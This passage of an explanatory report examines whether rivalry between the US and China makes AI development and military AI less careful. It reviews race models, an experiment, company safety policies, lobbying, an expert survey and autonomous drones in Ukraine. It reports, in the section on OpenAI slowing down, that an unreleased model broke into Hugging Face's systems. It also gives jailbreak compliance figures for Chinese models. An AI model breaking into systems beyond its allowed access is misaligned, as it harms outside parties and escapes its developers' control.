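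Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study a similar choice but let one state be ahead. They assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary how much worse a catastrophe is than losing. They find four possible situations:

- **Preemption:** both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- **Trust:** each state will pause if it expects the other to.
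- **Harmony:** both states pause because catastrophe would be so costly.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

American opponents of a pause fear subversion, which the invented game can't produce because its two states are identical. Roussel and colleagues find that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when winning brings less advantage or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible. They think there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that fear of losing control is growing and will create more. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, though their model also often leads states to race.

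The prospect of a worse disaster doesn't always deter racing. In the invented game, if one state is already racing, the risk of disaster is the same whatever the other does, so racing would still be the other's best reply even if a disaster meant losing 1,000 points. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for conditions in which states race even though a disaster would harm all of them severely.

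This result depends on the second racer adding no risk. Suppose each state that races has an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster. If *p* is 0.2 and both race, the total risk is 36% and each state's expected payoff is −4, the same as if it held back while its rival raced. If *p* is higher, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races. So people who say that America might as well race because China will do so anyway are also assuming that American racing adds little to the danger. That assumption is doubtful if Chinese companies learn from American models, because an American advance would then make the Chinese project more dangerous too.

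### Desperate followers and safer technology

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead is always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that this isn't always true if states can delay using a technology until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is too weak to have much chance of winning, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may risk using a technology it doesn't yet understand. If it catches up, it can be more careful, because it has a reasonable chance of winning without taking that risk.

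This complicates Anthropic's case for keeping China 12 to 24 months behind, because the same lead that gave American companies more time might make Chinese ones less careful. Which effect is larger would depend on how badly Beijing wanted to avoid losing and whether a hasty Chinese project had a real chance of winning. In the model, a lead so large that China gave up would be safest, but no policy has come close to producing one.

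Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In the invented game, if *p* is 0.15 and the two states trust each other, both hold back and there is no disaster. If researchers then reduce *p* to 0.10, racing alone is worth 7, more than the 6 from holding back, so both states race and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 10%. If researchers reduce *p* to 0.01, both still race, but the chance of disaster is only 1%. So sharing safety methods with a rival, as Rendall and colleagues suggest, could do harm if the methods removed only some of the danger and the danger had been holding both states back. There is little sign that the danger is holding anyone back now, so sharing the methods today would more likely just make the race safer.

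### Does it help if one side slows down?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a disaster, so it might as well stay in and hope to win.

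Their model gives more hope for one-sided restraint than the claim that "if we stop, they will not" suggests. If one firm can convince the others that it will go slower and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect, though presumably not if it promised safety but really aimed to win.

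The same thing can happen in the race between two teams, although Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss it. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and enmity is 0.5. In the normal race its safety is 0.2, and so is its expected payoff. If it could commit to complete safety before its rival chose, the rival would win with a safety level of almost 0.9. The leader values that at about 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, so it does better by letting the rival win. But the commitment has to be impossible to break, because the leader would be tempted to cut its safety slightly and win. If enmity is 1, the leader gets nothing from losing, so it will never make such a commitment.

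Governments would find it hard to make a believable commitment to safety. Even if a company publishes its safety budget, a rival state may suspect that the main work is happening in a secret laboratory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses when two firms will slow down without a binding promise. In its model, each firm can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than AI can, and a disaster can happen only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

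If AI starts level with safety research, the firms do better by pacing together than by racing together once the yearly risk from racing passes a threshold. That threshold is (1 − *g*) times profit growth when both race, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a share of AI's fastest possible speed. Faster safety research therefore lowers the threshold. For example, if profits grow by 20% a year when both race and safety research goes half as fast as AI can, the threshold is 10% a year.

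Firms may race even when they would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, pace when it is high, and might do either in between, depending on what each expects of the other. Even very fast safety research doesn't rule out racing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces may have to give up its lead. Only the most advanced AI creates risk in the model, so a follower adds none by catching up, and it always races until it does. Amodei wants American companies to slow down and still stay ahead of China, which would be harder than pacing in the model. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government should find pacing easier than the model's firms do in one respect, because it ought to care about more than lost profits.

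Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide its best model for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating is more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, usually find that knowing more makes the race more dangerous. Their teams choose only once, so knowledge only helps them decide how much to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other and can respond if the other speeds up, which is closer to how states behave. Unreleased models are therefore a problem for any attempt to slow down. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it.

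### An experiment with 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each participant played a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between a safe move, which took them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

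Unsafe moves also earned a player 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. But they put the winner at risk of losing everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who chose unsafe moves half the time would have had a 30% chance of losing everything.

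Two players who always made safe moves could expect 59 points each. If both always made unsafe moves, they could expect slightly more in the 10% group (61 points), but far less in the 60% group (27) and the 90% group (7).

Before the experiment, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected fewer unsafe moves when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose unsafe moves about 56% of the time in both groups. They also expected players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, to predict unsafe moves, but it didn't.

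Players in the 10% group chose unsafe moves more often, 64% of the time. The researchers added this group after seeing how the first two groups behaved, and it had a different mix of nationalities. In the 10% group, 69% of players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. When the researchers adjusted for nationality and other differences, the groups no longer differed clearly.

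The researchers then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. If a player had just made a safe move and the rival an unsafe one, the player's odds of choosing an unsafe move next were about 1.8 times as high as if the rival had also played safe (a coefficient of 0.61). That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Without adjusting for each player's first move, the coefficient was 0.64.

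The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had made safe moves, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without the adjustment for first moves. For players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimate instead linked being ahead with more unsafe moves. Cause and effect are hard to separate here because people who like unsafe moves also tend to get ahead.

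Fernández Domingos and Han point out that people often return a rival's last move in other repeated games, so the copying might have little to do with racing. Players were also more likely to choose a safe move after their rival had made one, which offers some hope for restraint. A government that visibly slowed down might get a similar response, but strangers playing for £2 are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The players also saw every move their rival had made, and governments can't see everything their rivals do.

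The experiment can't show that competition makes people careless, because every player had a rival and unsafe moves earned more in each round anyway. It also left out the shared disaster central to most of the models, since only a winner could lose their earnings. In a real race to superintelligence, a state that stayed careful and lost could still suffer from the winner's mistake. A better test for governments would compare people with and without a rival, make both players lose earnings in a disaster, and let them negotiate before choosing.

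## Has rivalry between states made AI development less careful in practice?

Rivalry with China has probably made the American government slower to regulate AI, although many of the people who cite China as a reason not to regulate would oppose regulation anyway. There is less evidence that the rivalry has made companies careless. OpenAI and Anthropic both take competitors' behaviour into account in their safety policies, but their closest competitors are American. OpenAI also held back work on its strongest models in the weeks after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.

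### Foreign rivals and domestic ones

Competition with another American company could lead a developer to cut its safety tests short just as easily as rivalry with China could. To attribute the cuts to rivalry with China, one would want evidence that the company made them after a Chinese release, that insiders gave China as the reason, and that the company behaves differently when only an American competitor has released a model.

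The timing of a decision proves little by itself, because developers release models so often. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions a recent period in which six models came out in three months. At that rate, nearly any decision will come within a couple of weeks after somebody's release. The reasons insiders give for a decision are more useful, especially if they give them in private, because in public a company has much more reason to say that it is racing China than that it is racing Google.

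Discussions of the race with China often leave out competition among American companies. In May 2024, eight months before DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post later reported that staff had squeezed the safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in March 2023. For most of that time OpenAI's serious competitors were all American. Because companies were already hurrying, anyone who blames China for a rushed test has to show that Chinese competition made them hurry more.

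### What Washington did

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked a Biden executive order that had required AI companies to report basic safety information to the government. DeepSeek released R1 the same day. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, as saying R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". Sacks said the order had held American companies back without regard to whether China would hold back its own. Republicans had promised the repeal in their election platform six months earlier, so R1 can't have been the reason for it.

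Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the idea of a race with China is central to the administration's deregulation. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the White House titled "Winning the Race", partly supports this. In it, the administration promised to remove barriers to AI development and discouraged US states from regulating AI. It also planned to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety guidance. Deleting references to diversity doesn't help the US build AI faster than China, so the administration plainly had other aims as well. The plan also supported both research on controlling AI and government tests of frontier models for security risks.

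Opponents of state AI laws have argued for years that regulation would help China win the AI race. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Arbel and Tokson quote the leader of a trade association, who called the ban "important in the race against China", and advertisements warning that "we can't let China get the upper hand". The Senate removed the ban by 99 to 1. In December Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI rules, and a month later Sacks worried that "1,200 different AI laws" could make America lose the race, as Fortune (2026) reported. Companies would object to following fifty sets of rules even if China made no AI.

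A decision in May 2026 is easier to link to China. Trump was about to sign an order for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Developers could have asked the government whether a model was powerful enough to qualify, then given officials and trusted companies early access to find and fix security flaws. The draft ruled out mandatory licences. About three hours before the ceremony, the White House called off the signing. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump said, explaining that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

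According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Kahn (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also lobbied against the order. One source's simpler explanation was that Trump "just hates regulation".

Twelve days later Trump signed a version of the order that gave officials up to a month to vet a model, according to Fortune (2026), instead of the 90 days in the earlier draft. If the argument about China explains the difference, it took two months off the time officials had to vet each model. But the order kept the review, so the administration must have weighed the fear of losing the lead against other fears, probably including what the newest models could do to American computer networks.

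In July, Sacks used Kimi K3 as a new example in his case against AI regulation. The day after Moonshot announced the model, he called it "concerning" and complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He may have been answering Anthropic, which five weeks earlier had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests. Over the weekend he also blamed the safeguards in American models, writing that "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness," according to Fortune (2026).

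None of this explains K3. Anthropic's blocking power was only a proposal, so it couldn't have slowed anyone down, and K3 was about as good as expected from the existing trend for Chinese models. Sacks's reaction shows how quickly people can use a Chinese release to argue against American rules. It is weaker evidence that anyone became less careful, because there is no clear sign that a company or an agency dropped a safeguard in response.

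### Competitors in the safety policies

Companies reacted to R1 quickly. Arbel and Tokson write that Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built it. Altman called it invigorating to have a new competitor and said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. Neither reaction is much evidence about safety. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, but it had said in December that the model would come out around then.

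Three months after R1, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards it needs before releasing a dangerous model. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

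The clause makes some sense for misuse. Once anyone can download a model that will help with a cyberattack, OpenAI protects few people by refusing the same help. But it makes no sense for loss of control, because a competitor's uncontrollable AI doesn't make OpenAI's own models any safer to run. OpenAI did not distinguish between the two risks in its announcement.

It also did not mention China. A Chinese open-weight model is the most obvious trigger for the clause, but an American company could trigger it too. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever used the clause. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

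Anthropic went further in February 2026. In the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures (Anthropic, 2026). Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

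Insiders gave these reasons themselves, so there is little doubt that competition led Anthropic to withdraw a promise. But neither statement mentions China, and one of the changes suggests that China wasn't the main concern. Anthropic turned "Security Level 4", a RAND standard for protecting AI models against most attacks by capable states' hackers, into a recommendation for the whole industry. A company worried mainly about China would have had good reason to keep that standard as its own commitment.

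GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' safety measures if they were more effective and it could adopt them at a similar cost. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". A policy tied to competitors could make a company more careful as well as less, depending on what the competitors do.

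### How careful are Chinese developers?

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic warns that a close race would mean less testing, and gives two figures to show that Chinese developers already take less care. The first is that only three of the 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic doesn't say who made this count. A company could also run such tests without publishing the results.

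The second figure comes from a September 2025 CAISI report, which found that R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. CAISI has a stake in such comparisons, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to weapons of mass destruction far more often than American frontier models did.

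Both tests measured how well a model resists misuse, not whether its developers can control it. The results are also less informative for open-weight models, whoever makes them, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

Chinese developers face stricter written rules than American ones, but those rules deal mostly with what an AI service tells people in China. They haven't stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing models that strangers can easily misuse. China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and algorithm registration for any public service that could influence public opinion. The measures also ban content that threatens state power, promotes terrorism or spreads harmful falsehoods, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated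 content. American federal law has no equivalent.

These rules complicate the argument some Americans make that regulation would lose the race. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry representatives and several senators linked unrestricted AI development with American values. One speaker warned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". Chinese companies narrowed the gap from as much as 14 months to between four and eight while subject to those regulations. Other rules, such as a long review before every release, might have slowed them more.

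Even if Chinese companies are less careful, rivalry may not be the reason. Chorzempa told Thompson that some of them expect the Americans to solve the safety problems first. They also have fewer chips to spare for tests and have faced less outside scrutiny. A former American official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results languished inside the government. The official adds that K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute. Blaming rivalry would require evidence that Chinese companies tested less as they got closer to the Americans, or as their government pressed them to catch up, and nobody seems to have measured that.

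### When OpenAI slowed down

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. By 18 August OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many of its hacking-related experiments could not resume until they met a stricter security standard. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the extra compute needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

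In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, Reuters reported. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

OpenAI's decision to stop is the best evidence so far against the view that racing always makes developers careless. It stopped when K3 had just come out, one of Trump's best-known advisers was saying that America could lose, and its American competitors were still releasing models. It also had the money and chips to carry on, which counts against what Ferguson (2026) had written in a June paper for the Hoover Institution, that the only limits on the AI races were financial and physical.

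But OpenAI stopped after one of its own models had attacked another company, so the threat of lawsuits and regulation may have outweighed the pressure to race. OpenAI was also several months ahead of Moonshot and could lose a few weeks without falling behind. It might have behaved differently if a Chinese company had been level with it, as in Anthropic's warning.

Haste might also explain how the break-in happened, but there is no public evidence that it does. OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments could not contain such capable models on their own, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That sounds like a technical misjudgement, which a company could make whether or not it was rushing.

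By its own account, OpenAI did feel the pressure. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause had hurt the company competitively and that a company holding back alone can lose ground. They discussed competition between companies separately from competition between countries. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay its own next model.

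### The lobbying record

American technology companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation well before R1 or even ChatGPT. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, traced this history in a 2026 paper with Liu, Snell and Hashim, one of whom summarised it for Transformer. In 2018, when senators questioned Zuckerberg after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, he warned that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

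In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his published reasons were mostly about the bill's design. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky.

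In its proposals for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright rules on training data. In August 2025 Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Fifteen months later Brockman signed OpenAI's call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Chinese models had not clearly fallen further behind, so something else must have changed OpenAI's position.

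People have also used the rivalry to support opposite policies. Biden's officials cited it when restricting chip exports to China. Nvidia and David Sacks cite it when arguing for selling more chips abroad, so that the world, including China, runs on American technology. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, described an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

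Transformer's account lists people using the argument, and was compiled by people who think the argument does harm. It shows convincingly that the argument has been useful to companies, but not how often the argument changed a decision. The Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that the argument sometimes failed badly.

### Cause or pretext?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the story of an American-Chinese race for global dominance began as a fiction and in significant ways remains one. He writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mostly between American companies. Rendall and colleagues cite him with approval and compare the AI industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in confrontation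 exaggerated a foreign threat.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's description fits the Chinese government better than it fits China's leading AI companies. But even if the race isn't real, believing in it could make people careless. The United States rushed to close the missile gap with the Soviet Union even though the gap didn't exist.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar distinction in an earlier paper, *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), which considered the dangers of race rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Rhetoric can also help start the race it describes if each side takes the other's talk seriously. Samm Sacks came across a possible example in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House released the AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's first line,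 about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is one person's remark, and Chinese regulators have continued to issue safety guidance since, including the May 2026 guidelines on AI agents.

Arbel and Tokson suggest that a race either puts companies under real pressure or gives them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. It could easily do both. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order that Trump refused to sign in May, but they accept that someone could sincerely think its review would do America more harm than good. Transformer's article also acknowledges that some of those who warn about China are true believers with legitimate concerns.

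Biden's officials seem to have sincerely believed that the US was in an AI race with China. Axios found that they talked about beating China even in background conversations, and more bluntly than in public. Yet the same administration introduced the safety reporting rules that Trump revoked. A government can therefore believe in the race and still regulate, though it is probably less likely to do so the more it thinks the rules would slow its companies down.

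One way to test whether China is a pretext is to ask whether people who cite it also accept conclusions that cost them money. Anthropic does to some extent, since it doesn't sell access to Claude in China, although the chip controls it wants would also hurt its competitors. Meta's record is harder to reconcile, because it funded a group that ran advertisements about the race with China, while a trade association that represents Meta and other companies opposed tighter controls on the chips China needs. A person could sincerely hold both positions, but both also serve the interests of a large technology company.

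Sacks may have phoned Trump in May because he feared China or because he invests in AI companies. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for cancelling. If he meant it, rivalry weakened the review even if China was only a pretext for Sacks.

### What 272 experts think

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI, including "competitive dynamics". The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then change their answers, over three rounds. They rated the severity of risks in their own areas of expertise from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe from each risk by 2030, first if organisations and governments took no new measures and then if they took pragmatic, cost-effective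 ones.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics tied for the highest severity, but the margin of error on the 16.6% figure spans 12.0% to 21.6%. The threshold for a catastrophe was also fairly low, because financial losses of more than $100 billion would count, as would more than a million deaths. When all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five.

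The survey can't separate rivalry between states from rivalry between companies. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as competition between AI developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems, so an expert worried only about American companies would have given the same answer as one worried only about states. Because the definition also assumes that competition makes developers less careful, the answers show how bad experts think the results of a race could be, but are no evidence that the race has changed anyone's behaviour.

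The experts thought that pragmatic measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, compared with about two-fifths for the other three risks in the table. This conflicts with the claim that restraint is futile. However, Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so some experts may have imagined a transparency law and others a treaty with China.

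## Does rivalry push armed forces to field AI sooner?

Rivalry has clearly pushed armed forces to field AI sooner in the war in Ukraine. Russia and Ukraine kept jamming each other's drones, so both built drones that can follow a target without a radio signal. Rivalry is also one reason the American and Chinese armed forces want AI. But the references to a rival in their official documents are mostly about its size or its technology in general, not a particular AI weapon.

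### Small models and cheap parts

An AI weapon can need far less computing power than a chatbot. Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly recognises vehicles and people with YOLOv5, an image-recognition model that anyone can download. The largest standard version of YOLOv5 has fewer than 150 million parameters, while the language model Kimi K3 has almost 20,000 times as many. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5 on a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots. Sanctions have not kept such parts out of Russia, because shops around the world sell them for civilian use. Of 705 AI-related components from Russian drones, more than half came from US-based companies and less than 9% from China.

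A simple weapon is easier to copy than a stealth fighter. China took 12 years to field a stealth fighter that was still inferior to the F-22. Russia received its first Iranian Shahed attack drones in August 2022 and was soon making its own version, the Geran. China displayed a lookalike in 2024, and the United States used its own copy in the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The Shahed's engine was itself a copy of a German one. But the original Shahed contained little or no AI, and software is harder to copy from a wreck. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* reports that engineers can replicate captured hardware within weeks, but that Russia and Ukraine both encrypt their software.

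### How jamming led to automatic targeting

Ukraine turned to drones because Russia had the larger army, and Russia had to do the same, according to War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal. Most of these drones relied on a radio link to an operator, which the other side could jam. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes how one Ukrainian unit found that some Russian drones flew back to wherever they last had a good signal. The unit switched its jammer on and off, so that a drone kept turning round until it ran out of fuel.

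One way round jamming was to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which Russia did first. But the cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives. The other was machine vision, which both sides had been working on since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2025). The operator of a Russian Molniya drone picks out a target on a screen. An onboard program then tracks the target by its contrast and movement, without identifying what it is, and keeps steering towards it if the signal fails.

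AI guidance is cheap enough to put on almost any drone. Bondar reports that the first Molniya model cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for the Lancet, a more sophisticated Russian drone. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 drones of the second Molniya model and 400 Lancets. Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that Ukraine added AI guidance to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to mid-range drones in 2026. The mid-range drones began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front that spring.

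In the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, a lead seldom lasts long. Ukraine usually innovates first, and Russia then copies the idea and produces it in larger numbers, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research centre CNA, estimated that the two sides developed new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. CEPA, a Washington think tank, gives an example from late 2025, when Russian armoured vehicles advanced under thick fog that blinded the ordinary cameras on Ukrainian drones. Ukraine fitted many of its drones with thermal cameras, and Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day in early December to four by the end of the year, though the cameras may not explain the whole drop.

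The best-documented case of action and reaction is the Geran's satellite-navigation antenna. Such an antenna can resist one fewer source of jamming than it has elements. CSIS traces the Geran's antennas from four elements in 2023 to eight by January 2025 and 16 by that March. An apparent Russian technical report from 2024 attributes the high rate at which Ukraine was stopping Gerans to a flawed antenna design. That rate had risen from 77% in February to 97% in May. This is unusually direct evidence that engineers changed a weapon in response to the enemy.

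But better antennas aren't AI, and rivalry doesn't always lead to more autonomy. The first Geran drones flew a fixed route with no operator. By early 2026 Russia had equipped Gerans with cameras and radios that let operators steer them in flight, partly to avoid Ukrainian air defences. Later that year, however, Russia introduced the Geran-4, which can detect and strike targets on its own, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.

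Both sides have fielded AI mostly to deal with practical problems, such as jamming, interceptors and a shortage of soldiers, and seldom mainly in response to the enemy's AI. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* similarly argues that problems in the field produce useful military AI more reliably than the best algorithms do. But Ukrainian officials also mention the rivalry itself. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that Ukraine must be "faster than the enemy in decision-making" and called AI a matter of survival.

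### How much do the drones decide?

In most AI weapons in Ukraine, a person still chooses the target, and the AI handles tasks such as tracking it or steering the last part of the flight. A Ukrainian programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* calls this "task-level autonomy".

| System | What a person does | What the machine does | Evidence |
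|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Molniya | Chooses the target | Follows it if the signal fails | Mass use |
| Ukrainian short- and mid-range drones with AI guidance | Chooses the target | Steers to it despite jamming | Mass use |
| Ukrainian DevDroid gun turret | Decides whether to fire | Finds and tracks people | Maker's account |
| Russian V2U, late 2025 version | Launches it | Probably finds, chooses and attacks targets | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |
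| Ukrainian drones tested near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Sets the area | Reportedly attacked anything in it | One industry source |

There is fairly good evidence that Russia has used the V2U drone as a fully autonomous weapon. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems, but those from October and November had no way to communicate with an operator. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon. She also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. That incident is weaker evidence, because V2Us still had modems a month later, so a person may have been involved.

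*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier report from Bondar's employer, CSIS, found no autonomy on the battlefield. The two findings may not conflict, because the earlier report used an American military definition that requires a system to cope with complex and unpredictable surroundings. A drone that attacks whatever looks like a vehicle might not meet that definition.

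The Ukrainian test is harder to assess. In June 2026 New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported it, citing a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry. The drones had a "Terminator mode" and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), but nobody has confirmed the claim. Arms makers also have a commercial reason to exaggerate. The Russian company Kronshtadt has advertised swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that it fielded them.

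Wartime pressure has not removed every safeguard. DevDroid could let its gun turrets fire automatically, but it told the BBC, in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, that it wouldn't until it knew when this was safe, because the turrets might hit friendly troops. Russia has been less careful with the V2U, which it kept using despite civilian casualties. The difference may depend on who gets hurt, since a turret that fires by mistake could easily kill the troops using it.

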